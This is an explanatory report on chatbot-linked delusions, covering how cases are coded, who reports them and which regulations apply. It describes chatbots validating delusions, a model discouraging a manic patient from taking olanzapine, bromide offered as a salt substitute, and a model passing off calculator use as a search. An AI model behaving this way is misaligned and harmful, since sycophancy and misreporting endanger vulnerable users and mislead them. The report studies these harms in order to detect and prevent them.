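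In this example, 15 psychiatrists suspect the chatbot within weeks or months, but only one publishes a report. The real number may be very different, but the history of GPT-4o suggests a similar gap. Users and relatives were describing the harm in emails to the company in March 2025, nine months before the first clinical report of ChatGPT delusions. The emails would not have met a journal's standards, but they arrived while the company could still have delayed the April update.

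### What each side can find

Unlike clinics, tests can stop a harmful model before it reaches anyone. Williams and Sheahan's team found that their replay would have caught one new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The finding was retrospective and the fault minor, but the same method could catch worse ones. A developer can also repeat a test on every new model, whereas a clinic learns about each model from new patients.

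But a company may not act on a harm its testers detect. OpenAI's testers noticed the sycophancy in the April update before release, and the company released the update anyway. It has since promised to block releases over such problems, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

Clinicians are more useful for failures that nobody has thought of. A test designer could easily imagine a user who thinks he is a prophet, but much less easily a woman who believes her husband is secretly writing the chatbot's replies, or a man who eats a cleaning chemical after reading about the dangers of salt. Relatives and journalists can find such cases too, and usually sooner, but they could not have measured the man's bromide level.

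Even a late case report can make further testing far more efficient. Suppose that the one-in-100,000 mistake happens only when the user is manic, and that manic users account for one in 10,000 conversations. The model then makes the mistake in one of every ten conversations with a manic user. A tester who learns of this link from a case report can simulate manic users and needs only 29 conversations, instead of 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

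## How reports are coded and classified

Finding out that a fault mostly affects manic users requires comparing many reports, which is hard when they are written in ordinary prose. One psychiatrist might write that a patient "thought the AI was alive", another that a patient "attributed sentience to the chatbot", and a sister that her brother "fell in love with a computer". The first two describe the same belief, and the third might. A coder has to read each account and assign it terms from a fixed list before anyone can count these patients.

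A code can describe the patient's symptoms, the model's behavior, the outcome or the chatbot's supposed role in the illness. For the man in London, the symptom was mania, the model's behavior was discouraging him from taking olanzapine, and the outcome was detention in hospital. A coder can take these three from the notes and the transcript, but has to judge what part, if any, ChatGPT played in causing his illness.

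A single code for "AI psychosis" would combine a symptom with a cause, so anyone using it to count cases would be assuming that the chatbot contributed. "Psychosis" may also be the wrong name for the symptom, because most reported patients have delusions without hallucinations or disordered thinking. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that some writers prefer "AI-associated delusions" for this reason.

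### What the medical vocabularies cover

Companies and regulators code drug reports with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) describes its five levels. The lowest holds synonyms and spelling variants, each linked to a preferred term for one medical concept. Preferred terms belong to increasingly broad groups, up to whole organ systems, so an analyst can count one symptom or several related ones. An analyst can use MedDRA to code a patient's delusion, but its scope excludes equipment and devices, so a term for what a chatbot wrote would not belong in it.

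The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a separate vocabulary for devices. Its seven groups of codes cover the device problem, the component, the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health, and the method, findings and conclusion of the manufacturer's investigation (IMDRF, 2026). The symptom terms mostly match MedDRA's.

The guide includes one AI example, in which software for reading chest X-rays misses pneumonia in a 73-year-old because its training data had too few elderly patients with other illnesses. The guide codes the device problem as a false negative result and uses two more codes to attribute the fault to the AI's training. Those two codes would also fit a chatbot whose training had made it sycophantic, but they would record why the chatbot failed, not what it wrote to the user.

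IMDRF does not seem to have a term for confirming a delusion. The nearest device problem in the guide is probably "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings". That term could just about cover an answer that offered bromide as a substitute for chloride, but it does not cover "You're not crazy", which is neither a result nor a reading. A coder who finds no match is supposed to use A27, "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available". If a chatbot confirmed one patient's delusion and told another to skip medication, both reports would get A27, and no one could distinguish them by searching the codes.

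Anyone can request a new term, but the process is slow. According to IMDRF's *Adverse Events Terminology* request form, the cut-off is 1 September and the new list comes out the following March, so a term requested in December 2026 could not appear before March 2028. In the latest round, the working group received 380 change requests and accepted 128, according to IMDRF's *Adverse Event Terminology Working Group Update* (2026). IMDRF's release notes (2026) list 43 modified device-problem terms and no new ones. Manufacturers don't have to wait, because the guide lets them add their own more specific terms beneath the existing ones.

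Two of the guide's rules would cause trouble even if its terms were better. The first bars coders from recording a device's normal function as a problem. An infusion pump that sounds an alarm because its tank is empty, for example, is working properly. A developer could argue that a chatbot trained to please users was also working as designed when it agreed with a user. The second rule bars coders from recording any harm they cannot confirm was related to the device. This rule is sensible for a broken hip implant, but it would exclude nearly every published case of delusions linked to a chatbot.

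### Four roles for the chatbot

The best-known typology of the chatbot's role is by Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The definitions below follow Torous's interview with the Harvard Gazette.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it | A person who was unlikely to fall ill starts using a chatbot and becomes psychotic |
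| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms | A patient whose illness is under control stays awake all night in a fake romance with a chatbot |
| Co-author | Encourages risky action through a story that develops over time | A British teenager breaks into Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the queen, after a chatbot endorsed his claim to be an assassin |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | Someone developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

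Torous calls cases where the AI was the catalyst the truest form of AI psychosis. He wants doctors to ask whether the AI played that role instead of whether a case is "AI psychosis".

The distinction between catalyst and amplifier could matter for research as well as for counting cases. People with a psychotic illness tend to jump to conclusions and see intentions where there are none, and a chatbot may make both tendencies worse. *Characterizing the spiral* suggests that previously healthy people may instead be vulnerable for more ordinary reasons, such as preferring information that confirms what they already think.

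One patient can fit several of the four roles because the roles are defined by different criteria. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's health beforehand, co-author on how the conversation developed, and object on what the patient believed. The Danish man had no psychiatric history, which suggests that ChatGPT was a catalyst, but it also helped build the story of the secret resistance movement, which suggests that it was a co-author.

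The object role has another difficulty. Torous's example is of someone already developing schizophrenia. But when a doctor meets someone like the software developer, who thought her husband was writing the chatbot's replies, the doctor can't know whether she would have become deluded about something else without the chatbot.

### How Vanderbilt's raters applied the roles

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, applied the typology to the 28 patients they had identified from hospital notes. Two raters assigned one role to each patient's case, and a third settled disagreements. They classified 18 cases as amplifier, six as object, three as catalyst and none as co-author, and one case fitted none of the roles.

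The raters defined a co-author as a chatbot that develops a harmful narrative through repeated exchanges. They probably found none because a psychiatrist's progress note seldom describes those exchanges. Bergson and colleagues recommend that future studies include chat logs.

The three catalysts are also hard to interpret, because the raters reserved that role for "previously healthy individuals". Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication, so the raters could hardly have found more than three catalysts, whatever the chatbots had done. Torous's version requires only that the patient had no history of psychotic illness, so it would include people with earlier depression or anxiety.

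The choice of definition affects many of these patients. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, but only ten patients fell outside the amplifier role, so the raters must have assigned at least seven first-episode patients to it. Torous describes patients in the amplifier role as having a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which most people in a first episode lack. The raters presumably, and reasonably, counted early warning signs or symptoms of another disorder as existing symptoms. A hospital that followed Torous's wording could report several times as many catalysts from the same notes.

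### Schemes built for AI

OpenAI codes users' messages for signs of illness and separately grades ChatGPT's replies as desired or undesired. This separation suits OpenAI, which can change the replies but rarely learns what happened to the user. The published grades are too coarse to show what was wrong with a reply, because an undesired one might have endorsed a delusion or merely failed to suggest a helpline.

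*Digital Adverse Events*, a proposal from psychiatry, defines a digital adverse event as an unintended negative outcome "temporally associated" with using a digital system, so a coder can record a harm without deciding what caused it. This is much closer to drug safety practice than IMDRF's rule is. The definition also covers milder problems, such as the dependence on ChatGPT that Hailey described to her therapist. Coders would classify each event by the type of problem, its severity, the user's vulnerability, the features of the system and the presumed mechanism. The presumed mechanism is a guess about cause, so it would be safer to make that field optional and have coders fill it in last.

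Another approach is to define the question before classifying anything. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) requires analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period the analysis covers. In the main example, the question is how many conversations per year involved an American user seeking support and a chatbot that encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

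The first search covered two public databases that collect news reports about AI. The one run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one from 2024 and three from 2025 were distinct individual cases. The rest were duplicates or composite stories, which describe a general problem instead of one event.

In the other source, the AI Incident Database, composites badly distorted the total for 2025. A language model estimated how many harms each matching entry described, and its estimates added up to two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composites, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 concerned individuals.

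Because news reports miss nearly all such conversations, Mengesha and colleagues also made estimates from OpenAI's percentages, ChatGPT's user numbers and each chatbot's share of web traffic:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

The total rose while the share fell, a pattern labeled "mitigating". The label is fairly uncertain, since the model gives it a weight of 59% after allowing for uncertainty, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable".

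The estimates in the millions are probably too high. OpenAI measured the share of bad replies in deliberately challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to ordinary ones, including those with other companies' chatbots. The estimates also count model behavior, whereas the news databases mostly record outcomes, such as a death or an injury. Most of the four million replies may have been followed by no injury, so the three cases and the four million replies are not competing counts of the same harm.

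### Whether two coders agree

A list of codes is of little use if people apply it differently. For the Human Line accounts, pairs of clinicians independently marked each item as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and Hamilton Morrin settled the disagreements. The pairs agreed on delusions in 70.8% of accounts and on harm to other people in 93.5%. Some of the agreement on harm would have happened by chance, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that the pairs coded harm more reliably.

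*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Morrin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52 for delusions and 0.27 for harm to others. Rearranging the formula gives a chance agreement of (0.708 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 39% for delusions and (0.935 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27) = 91% for harm to others. The table includes two more items for comparison.

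| Item | Accounts finally coded "present" | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 102 of 185 | 70.8% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Harm to others | 5 of 185 | 93.5% | 91% | 0.27 |
| Loss of sleep | 29 of 185 | 93.5% | 68% | 0.80 |
| First mental illness | 83 of 185 | 74.1% | 60% | 0.35 |

Chance agreement is high for harm to others because hardly any accounts mention it. Two raters who ignored the accounts and each marked a random 5% as "present" and the rest as "not mentioned" would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The clinicians agreed 93.5% of the time, only 3 percentage points more. For delusions, chance agreement was much lower, and the clinicians exceeded it by 32 percentage points.

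Rarity only partly explains the disagreement about harm to others. Only four accounts describe a death by suicide, and the raters agreed on every one, for a kappa of 1. They disagreed about harm to others in 12 accounts, though only five finally received that code. Some of those disagreements may have been trivial, such as one rater choosing "not mentioned" and another "explicitly absent". But a death is easier to recognize than harm to others, which might or might not include a threat or a neglected child. A clearer definition of harm to others would probably improve agreement more than extra raters would.

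The low kappa for a first mental illness casts doubt on how reliably coders can assign the four roles, because they have to know whether an illness is new to tell a catalyst from an amplifier. This should be easier to judge from hospital notes than from relatives' short accounts. Vanderbilt's raters agreed on the role 83.3% of the time, but Bergson and colleagues give no kappa. If each rater had used the roles in the same proportions as the final results, chance agreement would be about 47% and kappa about 0.68. That would be fairly good agreement, but both raters could still be wrong about the cause.

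### Coding Ms. A's case

The first episode Pierre and colleagues describe is a good one to code because they had both the clinical history and the log. The table uses the Human Line's ratings, plus a few items needed for this case.

| Detail | Type of code | Code |
|---|---|---|
| She believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT | Symptom | Delusion: present |
| She was agitated and spoke fast | Symptom | Agitation and rapid speech: present |
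| ChatGPT warned that a full download of his consciousness was impossible | Model behavior | Belief challenged: present |
| It described "digital resurrection tools" | Model behavior | Belief elaborated: present |
| It told her "You're not crazy" | Model behavior | Belief validated: present |
| She spent seven days in a psychiatric hospital | Outcome | Admission: present |
| Her delusions cleared | Outcome | Recovery: present |
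| She had no earlier psychosis, but had depression, a stimulant and severe sleep loss | Role | Catalyst: possible |
| ChatGPT added to the idea as her conviction grew | Role | Co-author: present |
| She believed ChatGPT was testing her | Role | Object: present |

The record should also include the model (GPT-4o) and a separate field for possible causes that came before the chat, in this case the stimulant, the antidepressant and the lost sleep. It should include both "challenged" and "validated" because ChatGPT did both, and recording only "validated" would make the conversation look more one-sided than it was.

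A coder who had to choose one role should probably choose co-author, because the log is direct evidence of it. Calling ChatGPT a catalyst would mean deciding that it set off the psychosis, which the case can't establish. The log fits Vanderbilt's definition of co-author but may not fit Torous's, which mentions risky actions, because the published history describes none that ChatGPT encouraged.

Coding the case in IMDRF's vocabulary would preserve much less. If OpenAI examined the log and could not determine the cause, it could code the component as computer software (G02008), the method as a log review (B24) and the conclusion as "Cause Not Established" (D15). ChatGPT's replies would be coded A27, which is used when no suitable term exists. Under a strict reading of the guide, the delusions and the week in hospital would get no codes of their own, because nobody had confirmed that the chatbot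 caused them.

Ms. A's second episode needs its own entry, linked to the first so that nobody counts her as two patients. By then she had a history of psychosis, so ChatGPT could no longer be a catalyst under either definition. It was again an object, because she believed it was taking over her phone. It was at most a possible amplifier, because GPT-5 did little to encourage her.

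## Designs for reporting systems

Coded reports are useful only if they reach someone who can compare them. For medicines and medical devices, that is usually a regulator. General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent, so doctors have mostly learned of each other's cases through journals and the press. Medicine offers three main designs for a better system:

| Design | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who sees it | How it fails |
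|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Patients, relatives, clinicians | Someone suspects a link | The regulator, often the company | Most people never report, and publicity affects who does |
| Mandatory company reports | The company | It learns of a harm that fits a legal definition | The regulator, and sometimes the public | The company has little reason to look, and other harms go unreported |
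| Active surveillance | Nobody, because analysts search health records | A planned search | The analysts and the regulator | Records seldom mention chatbots |

### Voluntary reports and the Yellow Card

Britain's Yellow Card scheme began as a way for doctors to report drug reactions, but patients, carers and the public can now use it too. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which runs the scheme, has a reporting service for software and AI, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. The service accepts reports of events that caused or nearly caused an injury, or that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment, even if the person reporting has only a suspicion.

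A product with few reports may still be unsafe. In 2025 the MHRA urged family doctors to report every suspected error by AI tools that transcribe or summarize appointments. It told Pulse that a search of its database had found no reports about such tools, although the Royal College of General Practitioners knew the tools could invent details. One doctor commented under the article that he wouldn't report a mistake he had caught in his own first draft, so he saw no reason to report one in the AI's.

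The MHRA also commissioned research on whether people would recognize and report harm from digital mental health tools. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, describe focus groups and interviews with 200 people: 131 adults who used or might use such tools, 39 teenagers, and 30 professionals such as family doctors, therapists and social workers. Ninety-three of the adults had a diagnosed mental health condition.

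The researchers assumed that people report harm only if they know the product can do harm, recognize that it is doing so, know where to report it, and feel able and motivated to. Participants expected problems with all four. Many saw no risk in the apps. They thought they would struggle to recognize harm in themselves, because their moods already went up and down and they might also be taking medication or having therapy. Few had heard of the Yellow Card, and none, including the health professionals, thought of it unprompted as the place to report. One participant described complaining as "a hard thing to do if you were in a bad place". Most said that if an app seemed to be making them worse, they would delete it and tell nobody, unless a professional had recommended it.

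People who report also gain little personally. Sending a Yellow Card brings them no treatment, compensation or other redress, and Humphreys and colleagues compare it to giving blood.

The research was qualitative, so it gives no percentages, and it concerned mental health apps rather than general-purpose chatbots. Chatbot delusions are probably even harder to report. Participants imagined an app that made them feel bad, but a user may feel wonderful after a chatbot tells him he is enlightened, and he may not want to delete it. Participants also trusted health professionals to spot harm for them, which works only if the professional knows about the chatbot and follows up. The Danish man's ward did not follow up even after he mentioned the chatbot.

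Participants wanted to be able to report from within the app, and many also wanted an independent body involved. The MHRA has since edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that people can report problems with digital mental health tools, according to *Digital Mental Health Technology*, its page on a project that runs until autumn 2028. The new wording will help people who visit the site, but most participants would never have visited it.

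### Mandatory reports and the device gap

The FDA requires manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals to report certain harms from medical devices, and it accepts voluntary reports from clinicians and patients, according to its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if it is not sure of the cause.

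These rules apply only to devices, and whether software is a device depends largely on its *intended use*. A product that its maker intends to diagnose or treat a disease is normally a device. The FDA infers this intent from the company's statements and from how it designs and distributes the product. OpenAI states in its terms that its products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Companies sell most mental health apps as wellness products, without any FDA review, and the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that counts as a device. By November 2025 it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for mental health.

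The law can therefore treat the same reply differently depending on which chatbot gave it. Suppose an authorized therapy chatbot discouraged a manic patient from taking olanzapine and he ended up detained in hospital. In the United States, the chatbot's manufacturer would probably have to report this. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot that did the same thing would have no such duty unless the chatbot was legally a medical device. Britain's reporting system for software has a similar limit, because it defines adverse incidents in terms of medical devices. A doctor could still write to either country's regulator about ChatGPT, but the regulator might have no power to make OpenAI investigate.

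The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed AI therapy on 6 November 2025 but did not close this gap. According to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair began by excluding broadly available generative AI tools from the discussion. The members considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They asked for "clear adverse-event reporting pathways for clinicians and patients", and monitoring for overuse and for changes in performance as the model was updated. They also wanted developers to measure, before release, how often the product missed safety events.

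The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds, in a passage about children, that someone should monitor for adverse events both in trials and in ordinary use. A law firm's account, Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), goes further and describes the committee as wanting mandatory reporting, with reports going to several destinations. Neither FDA document mentions a new mandate, so the weaker version is safer to rely on. In any case, the committee only advises the agency.

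Some of the public speakers raised issues outside the committee's brief. Two researchers warned that people were using general-purpose models for mental health support without any regulation, and two speakers from a consultancy proposed a single national registry. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly. Her objection also applies to general-purpose chatbots, which have far more users than any prescription product is likely to have.

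### Searching health records

Active surveillance doesn't depend on people choosing to report harm. The FDA's Sentinel system, for example, lets analysts search the records of insurers and hospitals. They can find everyone in those records who received a drug, count later diagnoses of the suspected harm, and compare the rate with that of similar patients on another drug. Voluntary reports can't provide such a rate because they don't show how many people took the drug.

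This search doesn't work for chatbots because nobody records chatbot use in patients' notes, whereas pharmacies record each prescription they fill. If hospitals added a standard question about chatbot use to their admission forms, analysts could run such searches every month, though they would still miss people who never reach a hospital.

### Collections built from the press

Two public collections already cover harms from any kind of AI, whatever its legal status. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project whose editors group published reports, mostly news stories, by incident. Anyone can suggest a report. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both can list a case within days, and readers can check the original articles.

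Collections of AI harms that rely on press reports overrepresent deaths and lawsuits because the press prefers to cover them. A case like that of the 13-year-old girl whose doctor wrote about her in a medical journal is likely to be missing unless a newspaper picks it up. These collections can alert a researcher to a new kind of harm, but a rising total may only reflect more coverage.

### What the new AI laws require

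In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues proposed requiring developers to report certain harms and letting users report voluntarily. The proposal borrows this combination from medical device reporting, but the product would not have to be a medical device. The government would start with a narrow set of harms and widen it as it learned what the reports were useful for.

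California adopted part of this in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's.

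One patient's psychosis would not qualify. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), resulting in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk

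The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Delusions in 51 patients would almost certainly not qualify, because each patient would have fallen ill in a separate conversation and confirming a delusion is not one of these behaviors. The law also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would exclude many small companion apps.

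The form is also unsuited to patients. It must include fields for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to include fields for which model was involved or what happened to anyone's health. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to lawmakers may be redacted to protect trade secrets. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary. It is unclear what consequences the reports will have, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

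The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because the definition depends on what a system can do and exempts only bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity. From 1 July 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report, which the office will publish.

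That report contains the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year, plus the operator's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The law forbids adding anything else, so the Danish man's case would not appear in it. A psychotic user who also mentioned suicide might add one to the count, or several if the chatbot referred him repeatedly, but readers could not tell from the count whether he came to harm. The count would also rise if an operator got better at detecting distress, so a high number could be a good sign.

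California amended this law in 2026 through Senate Bill 1119, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) lists as signed. According to the summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the bill changes the section on safety protocols and adds a chapter on children's safety. The summary lists no change to the section on annual reports.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition of harm. It defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to a person's health, or certain other damage. Harm to one person is enough, and a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital could reasonably count. Providers of "high-risk" systems must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, but an ordinary chatbot is not usually in that category. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents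 and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

This second duty has applied since August 2025 and could cover a case like the Danish man's, but models already on the market by then, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. A company could also argue, usually truthfully, that it doesn't know whether the chatbot led to the illness. And a company can only report cases it learns about. OpenAI would have had no obvious way of knowing that the Danish man was in hospital unless he or his doctors told it.

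Sixteen American states also passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. Despite these laws, the study finds a lack of incident reporting for commercial chatbots. It advises against separate rules for companion chatbots, because people also use general-purpose ones for company. A reporting system limited to products marketed as companions would have excluded most of the patients described earlier whose chatbot is known.

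### A minimal report form

A form for reporting harm from chatbots needs some questions that forms for drugs lack. The table shows a proposed form, filled in for the man in London with the details available in Shah and Morrin's report.

| Field | Reason for asking | Entry for the man in London |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting | Patients, relatives and clinicians notice different things | Psychiatrist |
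| Patient's age range, sex and a case code | Analysts can spot two reports about one person | Man, 30s |
| What happened, in the reporter's own words | A coder can assign terms later | Mania, belief that his brain had been rewired |
| Product | Nobody can investigate without it | ChatGPT |
| Model version and settings | Versions differ, and memory or custom instructions can change replies | GPT-4o, instructions in other chats unknown |
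| Dates of first use, first symptoms and key chats | They show the order of events and help identify the version | Took drugs a week before the emergency visit, transcript covers days in between |
| Hours of use, including at night | This is the nearest thing to a dose | Long conversations, hours not given |
| What the chatbot wrote, with the log if possible | A log is evidence of the model's behavior whatever caused the illness | Encouraged grandiose ideas, discouraged olanzapine, also advised sleep |
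| Sleep before and during use | Lost sleep can cause mania or result from it | About five hours in six nights |
| Drugs, medicines and recent changes | They are often the main rival explanation | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol |
| Earlier mental illness, including in the family | It helps to separate a new illness from a relapse | None in the patient |
| Outcome, and what changed before any recovery | It shows severity and whether stopping the chatbot could have helped | Detained, took olanzapine, stopped ChatGPT, recovered |

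Few people would complete all twelve fields during a crisis. Drug regulators generally accept a report that identifies a reporter, a patient, a product and an event, and a chatbot form could require the same four. The other fields would be optional, and the reporter could fill them in later.

Starting the form with an open question would avoid the kind of prompting that the Human Line's form for relatives contained. The form should also ask whether the chatbot ever disagreed or suggested getting help, because people seldom volunteer this. It should not ask reporters to decide whether the chatbot caused the illness, because an assessor can judge that later from the other answers.

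A report button inside the chatbot could automatically fill in the product, version, settings and dates, which users often can't do themselves. This is the best argument for reporting through the developer. But the company would then control the evidence against its own product, so the button should also send a copy of each report to an independent body.

### Objections

*Most harms would go unreported.* *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions never reached the reporting system. The four steps in the MHRA research help explain this figure. If half of the people who reached each step passed it, only about 6% of those harmed would report it (0.5⁴).

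Underreporting makes it impossible to calculate how common a harm is, but reports may still reveal a new harm. Suppose a fault harms 100 people and each has a 6% chance of being the subject of a report. The chance of at least three reports, the minimum that analysts commonly require before flagging a problem, is about 94%. If each person's chance is only 1%, which is plausible for people who don't know they are ill, the chance of at least three reports drops to about 8%. Small improvements in reporting could therefore make analysts much more likely to flag a problem.

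*Weak reports would swamp the useful ones.* This objection is more serious for chatbots than for most drugs, because so many people use chatbots. By the earlier rough estimate, about 243,000 of a chatbot's 900 million users would develop a psychotic disorder each year even if the chatbot were harmless. If one in 100 of these cases led to a report, the regulator would receive about 2,400 reports a year. If the chatbot raised the risk by 5%, the regulator would receive only about 120 more. One report in 21 would then concern an illness that the chatbot had caused, and nobody could tell which reports those were.

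Publicity would make this worse, as it did with statins in the Netherlands. The reporting system itself might also make it worse. Some participants in the MHRA research worried that people warned about side effects could come to believe they had them.

Reviewers should read the reports with logs first, because they can spot a faulty reply in a log without settling what caused the illness. Reports without logs would still be worth keeping, because an unusual detail that recurs in several of them could justify a closer look.

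*Reports would expose private information.* Chat logs contain private details about users and their relatives, so reporters should be able to send only the relevant passages, or none. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, lets doctors tell a manufacturer about a suspected problem with an FDA-regulated product without the patient's permission. That exception doesn't cover a chatbot that the FDA doesn't regulate, so doctors generally need the patient's permission to send its developer an identifiable case. A law that created a reporting system could extend the exception, but it would be better to ask patients whenever they are well enough to answer.

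*Reports would become evidence in court.* OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, according to JCOTS, which gives it reason to fear written records of other alleged harms. Patients may hesitate to mention illegal drugs, and a hospital may not want to document that it ignored a patient's remark about ChatGPT. Medical device law addresses some of these concerns by providing that a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and chatbot laws could do the same.

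California's Senate Bill 53 keeps incident reports out of public view. That may encourage candor, but it also prevents outside doctors and researchers from noticing when two reports describe the same fault. A reporting system could publish a short anonymized entry for each report, with the model version and the type of reply, without revealing most of what companies and patients want to keep private. The FDA already publishes individual medical device reports with patients' identities removed.

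If companies have to report harms only once they discover them, they have an incentive not to look. Requiring them to offer a report button and publish how many reports they receive would weaken that incentive, because a company could hardly claim not to know about complaints sent through its own product.

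## How clinical findings reach AI developers

Without such a system, a psychiatrist who finds a dangerous reply in a patient's log has to report it to the developer some other way. The table compares the main routes and roughly how fast each one is.

| Route | Who controls it | Speed | Does the sender learn what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk or web form | Developer | Minutes to send, no fixed time for action | Not necessarily |
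| Clinician panel | Developer, which picks the members and the questions | Weeks to months | Partly, from later test results |
| Support group | Volunteers | Days to reach other members, longer to reach a developer | Only informally |
| Published paper | Clinicians and journal editors | Months | Only if the company comments |
| Regulator | Officials, within their legal powers | Months to years | Depends on the regulator |
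| Press | Journalists | Days to months | Often, from the company's comment |
| Lawsuit | Plaintiffs and the court | Sometimes a quick public response, but years to finish | The plaintiff does, the clinician may not |

### Writing to the company

A doctor who contacts OpenAI's help center reaches a virtual assistant first, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. OpenAI also has a Report Content form, which it describes as a place to report possible policy violations or illegal content. A chatbot reply such as "You're not crazy" does not obviously fit either category.

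Other developers' forms suit patients even less. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults, four of them run by developers. Of those four, only OpenAI's Report Content form accepted safety incidents. The other three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took reports of security vulnerabilities. The survey did not cover Meta or Character.AI.

Anthropic accepts feedback by email on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and delusions. Users can also complain about a conversation by sharing it anonymously through a feedback button, and Anthropic tests newer models by having them continue some of these conversations with older models. In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a broader set used to test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected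 course only 10% of the time, which Anthropic attributes partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback.

A patient who shares a bad conversation could improve a later model. But because conversations are shared anonymously, Anthropic can't ask whether the patient was hospitalized, and the patient never learns whether the conversation helped.

### What OpenAI's clinicians did

The best-documented route is OpenAI's Global Physician Network. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had earlier reported that the company worked with more than 90 doctors. By October 2025, the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who had practiced in 60 countries.

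More than 170 clinicians worked on an update to GPT-5. They wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, analyzed and rated the replies of different models, and gave general advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review them, trained the model to follow them, and measured the results.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o:

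| Type of conversation | Replies reviewed | Drop in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates with them. If half of GPT-4o's replies about psychosis and mania were undesired, a 39% drop would still leave about 30% of replies undesired.

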